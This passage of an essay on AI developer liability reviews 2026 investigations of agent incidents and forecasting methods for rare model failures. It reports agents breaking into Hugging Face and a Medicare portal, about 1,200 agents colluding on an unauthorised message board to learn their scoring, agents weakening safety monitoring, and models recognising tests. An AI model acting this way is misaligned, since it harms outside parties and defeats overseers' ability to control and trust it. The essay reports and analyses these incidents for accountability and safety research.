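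Researchers cannot isolate the effect of liability because no developers face the same publicity and regulators without the risk of being sued. Lawsuits also create some of the other pressure on developers. Adam's conversations became national news because his parents included them in a complaint, and his father testified before a Senate panel the next month.

Figures on safety spending or staffing would be better evidence than announcements, but no public figures link either one to liability. The only such figure in the Raine complaint is for computing power. The family alleges that OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research and systematically failed to provide enough. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on catastrophic risks, said after resigning in 2024 that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI made the pledge in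 2023, before any of these suits, so neither the pledge nor the alleged failure to meet it shows how a developer responds to liability.

A useful dataset would divide spending by type of harm, so that researchers could compare spending on harms that have led to lawsuits with spending on harms that haven't. It would also have to separate testing from investigation, since a safety budget could pay for either.

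### Who investigated the incidents of 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) counted 19 cases of misbehaving agents that OpenAI had disclosed by 16 October. Some disclosures were slow. One of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

The table shows three other investigations, each with a different kind of access.

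| What happened | Who investigated | What they could examine | How long disclosure took |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July | OpenAI, and outside researchers at its invitation | The outsiders had six days on site and could not question the main model | Hugging Face reported the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its models on 21 July |
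| A Claude model attacked a real software project during a government test in July | The UK AI Security Institute, which had run the test, and Anthropic | The institute could replay the scenario with changes | Both published findings in October |
| Claude models took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use | Anthropic | Its own evaluations and internal use | Anthropic published its review on 9 October, and one July case took two months to detect and report |

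The outside researchers at OpenAI came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, although OpenAI's own 37-page account covers more. They planned to spend two days there, and OpenAI let them return twice. They wrote in the opening of their report, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

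Some readers who commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* praised the investigators' work but didn't think it should be called independent. They objected that OpenAI had chosen the period and the questions, could remove text, and could decline to invite the same people next time. Their criticism of the terms is fair, because the investigators depended on OpenAI's permission and lacked the legal powers that air-crash investigators have.

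OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the attack, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution for a model that had attacked another company, but it prevented the investigators from rerunning the incident with one condition changed, which is among the best ways to find a cause.

The UK AI Security Institute could do this. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed its test and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often said that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test. However, the institute was investigating its own test, which it had run with internet access on and some safeguards off, so it was not disinterested either.

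Investigating can be expensive. METR's team estimated that it used about $400,000 of AI processing at OpenAI's normal prices, and OpenAI covered the cost. The team had too little time to read the agents' records, so it relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, one of which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, the AI analysing the records failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. Human investigators caught that mistake but couldn't check everything.

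### What the tests had missed

OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face until after the attack, according to Fortune. The agents were taking a test at the time, and its score would have shown only how many hacking tasks they completed. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring them.

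The investigation also found that the test itself probably contributed to the incident. METR's team estimated that agents could not break into 30–40% of the target programs by the intended route. Several readers argued that impossible tasks like these encourage agents to cheat, which is plausible, but the team could not check this by giving the main model a fairer test. OpenAI concluded in its own report that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged the incident as unsafe. If so, the failure was in not applying an existing precaution to research, which the agents' average test scores could not have shown.

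After its review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This should prevent similar accidents during testing, but testers may learn less about how the models behave on the real internet.

Reporting rules can easily miss such cases. The federal "kill switch" bill, for example, would require reports only of certain serious events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The Hugging Face attack reached a real company's systems, but it began in a structured test, so OpenAI might have argued that it didn't have to report the attack.

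### Candour and the FTC

In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

A developer that has investigated its failures thoroughly has more of these documents to hand over. Cybersecurity lawyers asked for fewer written reports after courts ordered two companies to disclose theirs, and AI developers could do the same. They could also hire investigators through a law firm, as Cruise did, and claim privilege over the results.

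Companies that publish incidents can quickly draw government warnings. On 9 October, the day Anthropic published its review, the Trump administration's Super Intelligence Force responded to the company's disclosure of a breach by warning that it would not tolerate "delayed notification", Eastland reported. A company that investigates an old incident now risks punishment for finding it late.

So far there is no sign that developers have stopped disclosing incidents. On 20 October, after the FTC had confirmed its subpoenas, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders cannot count the incidents that companies chose not to investigate.

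### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Researchers are also trying to estimate the risk of failures that have not happened yet. Jones and colleagues, for example, extrapolate from the test questions with the highest estimated probability of a bad answer.

If the probability of a bad answer is written as 10⁻ᵏ, *k* is 6 for a one-in-a-million chance. The method assumes that among the riskiest questions, *k* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of questions grows tenfold. For example, in a test of 1,000 questions, the riskiest 1% might each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer (*k* = 6), and the riskiest 0.1% at least a one-in-10,000 chance (*k* = 4). Since *k* fell by a third, it should fall by another third, to 2.67, for the riskiest question in 10,000, and then to 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000. That last question would produce a bad answer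 about once in 60 attempts, even though the original test might not have produced any.

Across all the misuse tests, these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error. Jones and colleagues extrapolated to at most 1,000 times as many questions as they had tested. Forecasting a billion queries from a test of 1,000 would mean extrapolating to a million times as many.

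The method did worse on a harder test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to real prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

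A forecast of a model's behaviour can fail badly if the test lacks a rare kind of prompt. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to grant a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably not contain one, but ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. No forecasting method can fix this if the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare ones.

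Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model to fail in ways that the forecast can predict. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models riskier. On the toxic prompts, the typical improvement for one small model was about threefold. The idea is promising, but they tried it only on small models.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use fewer answers to estimate how likely a model is to answer a given question harmfully. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its answers, and then correct for the alteration. Suppose 10 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and each was 200 times as likely to come from the altered model as from the original. The original model's estimated risk is 10 ÷ 500 ÷ 200, or one in 10,000.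 At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of including no harmful ones.

This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling to reach similar estimates. It also showed that Microsoft's Phi-4 had less than a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance when the request was reworded without changing its meaning. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most leading models.

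In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers take conversations that users had with an older model, have a new model write the next reply, and count the bad replies. Because they keep the earlier messages, they can test the new model partway through a long conversation, which the Raines say OpenAI failed to do with GPT-4o.

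Williams and colleagues compared their predicted rates with the rates after release. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five. The worst for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 35.2. It was for a harmless-sounding behavior, where the model used its browser as a calculator but acted as though it had searched the web. Overall, the predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model, but they were more useful when a rate had changed substantially.

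These simulations are also of little use for very rare failures. The researchers acknowledge that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. (The chance that it appears is about 10%.) Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with abilities its predecessor lacked, so this method would probably not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face.

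### Forecasts and reasonable care

These methods weaken the defence that no reasonable testing programme could have found a rare failure. In negligence cases, courts expect developers to use techniques that are common in their field. OpenAI would struggle to argue that replaying old conversations is impractical, because its own staff have replayed about 1.3 million. Other developers with many users could also replay theirs. Williams and colleagues also tried the method on a public collection of chats. The estimates were less accurate but still informative, so a small developer or an outside expert could use it too.

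Their results could also help victims challenge a developer's test scores. OpenAI reports scores for how its models handle prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, those scores correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall only 54% of the time, little better than chance. Replaying ordinary conversations was right 92% of the time in the same comparison. One reason to distrust traditional tests is that models can easily recognise them. A GPT-5.2 model labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every kind of traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations.

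A forecast would let a court compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it should prevent. Suppose a developer forecasts that one medical answer in a million will be dangerous, and it gives a billion such answers a year. If one dangerous answer in a hundred leads to a $2 million injury, the developer should expect ten injuries a year, costing $20 million in total. Skipping a $5 million fix would then be careless.

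Forecast error makes this comparison less certain. If the forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected harm is between $2 million and $200 million. With a factor of five, it is between $4 million and $100 million. In both cases the fix would cost more than the expected harm at the low end and far less at the high end, and each side could hire an expert to defend the figure that helped its case. A court would find it easier to ask whether the developer made a forecast using a recognised method, and what it did about the result.

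That standard would encourage forecasting, but developers might hesitate to forecast until courts adopt it. If a developer forecasts ten injuries and releases the model anyway, the victims' lawyers can show the forecast to a jury. The release may be reasonable if the only fix costs $100 million, but the forecast will still look callous and could increase punitive damages. That risk remains under strict liability, but the developer gains more from forecasting because it owes compensation whether or not it makes a forecast.

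Forecasts can be useful even when their totals are badly wrong. Jones and colleagues' method requires a developer to find the ten test questions that came closest to producing a bad answer. Engineers can investigate those ten as near misses before anyone is hurt.
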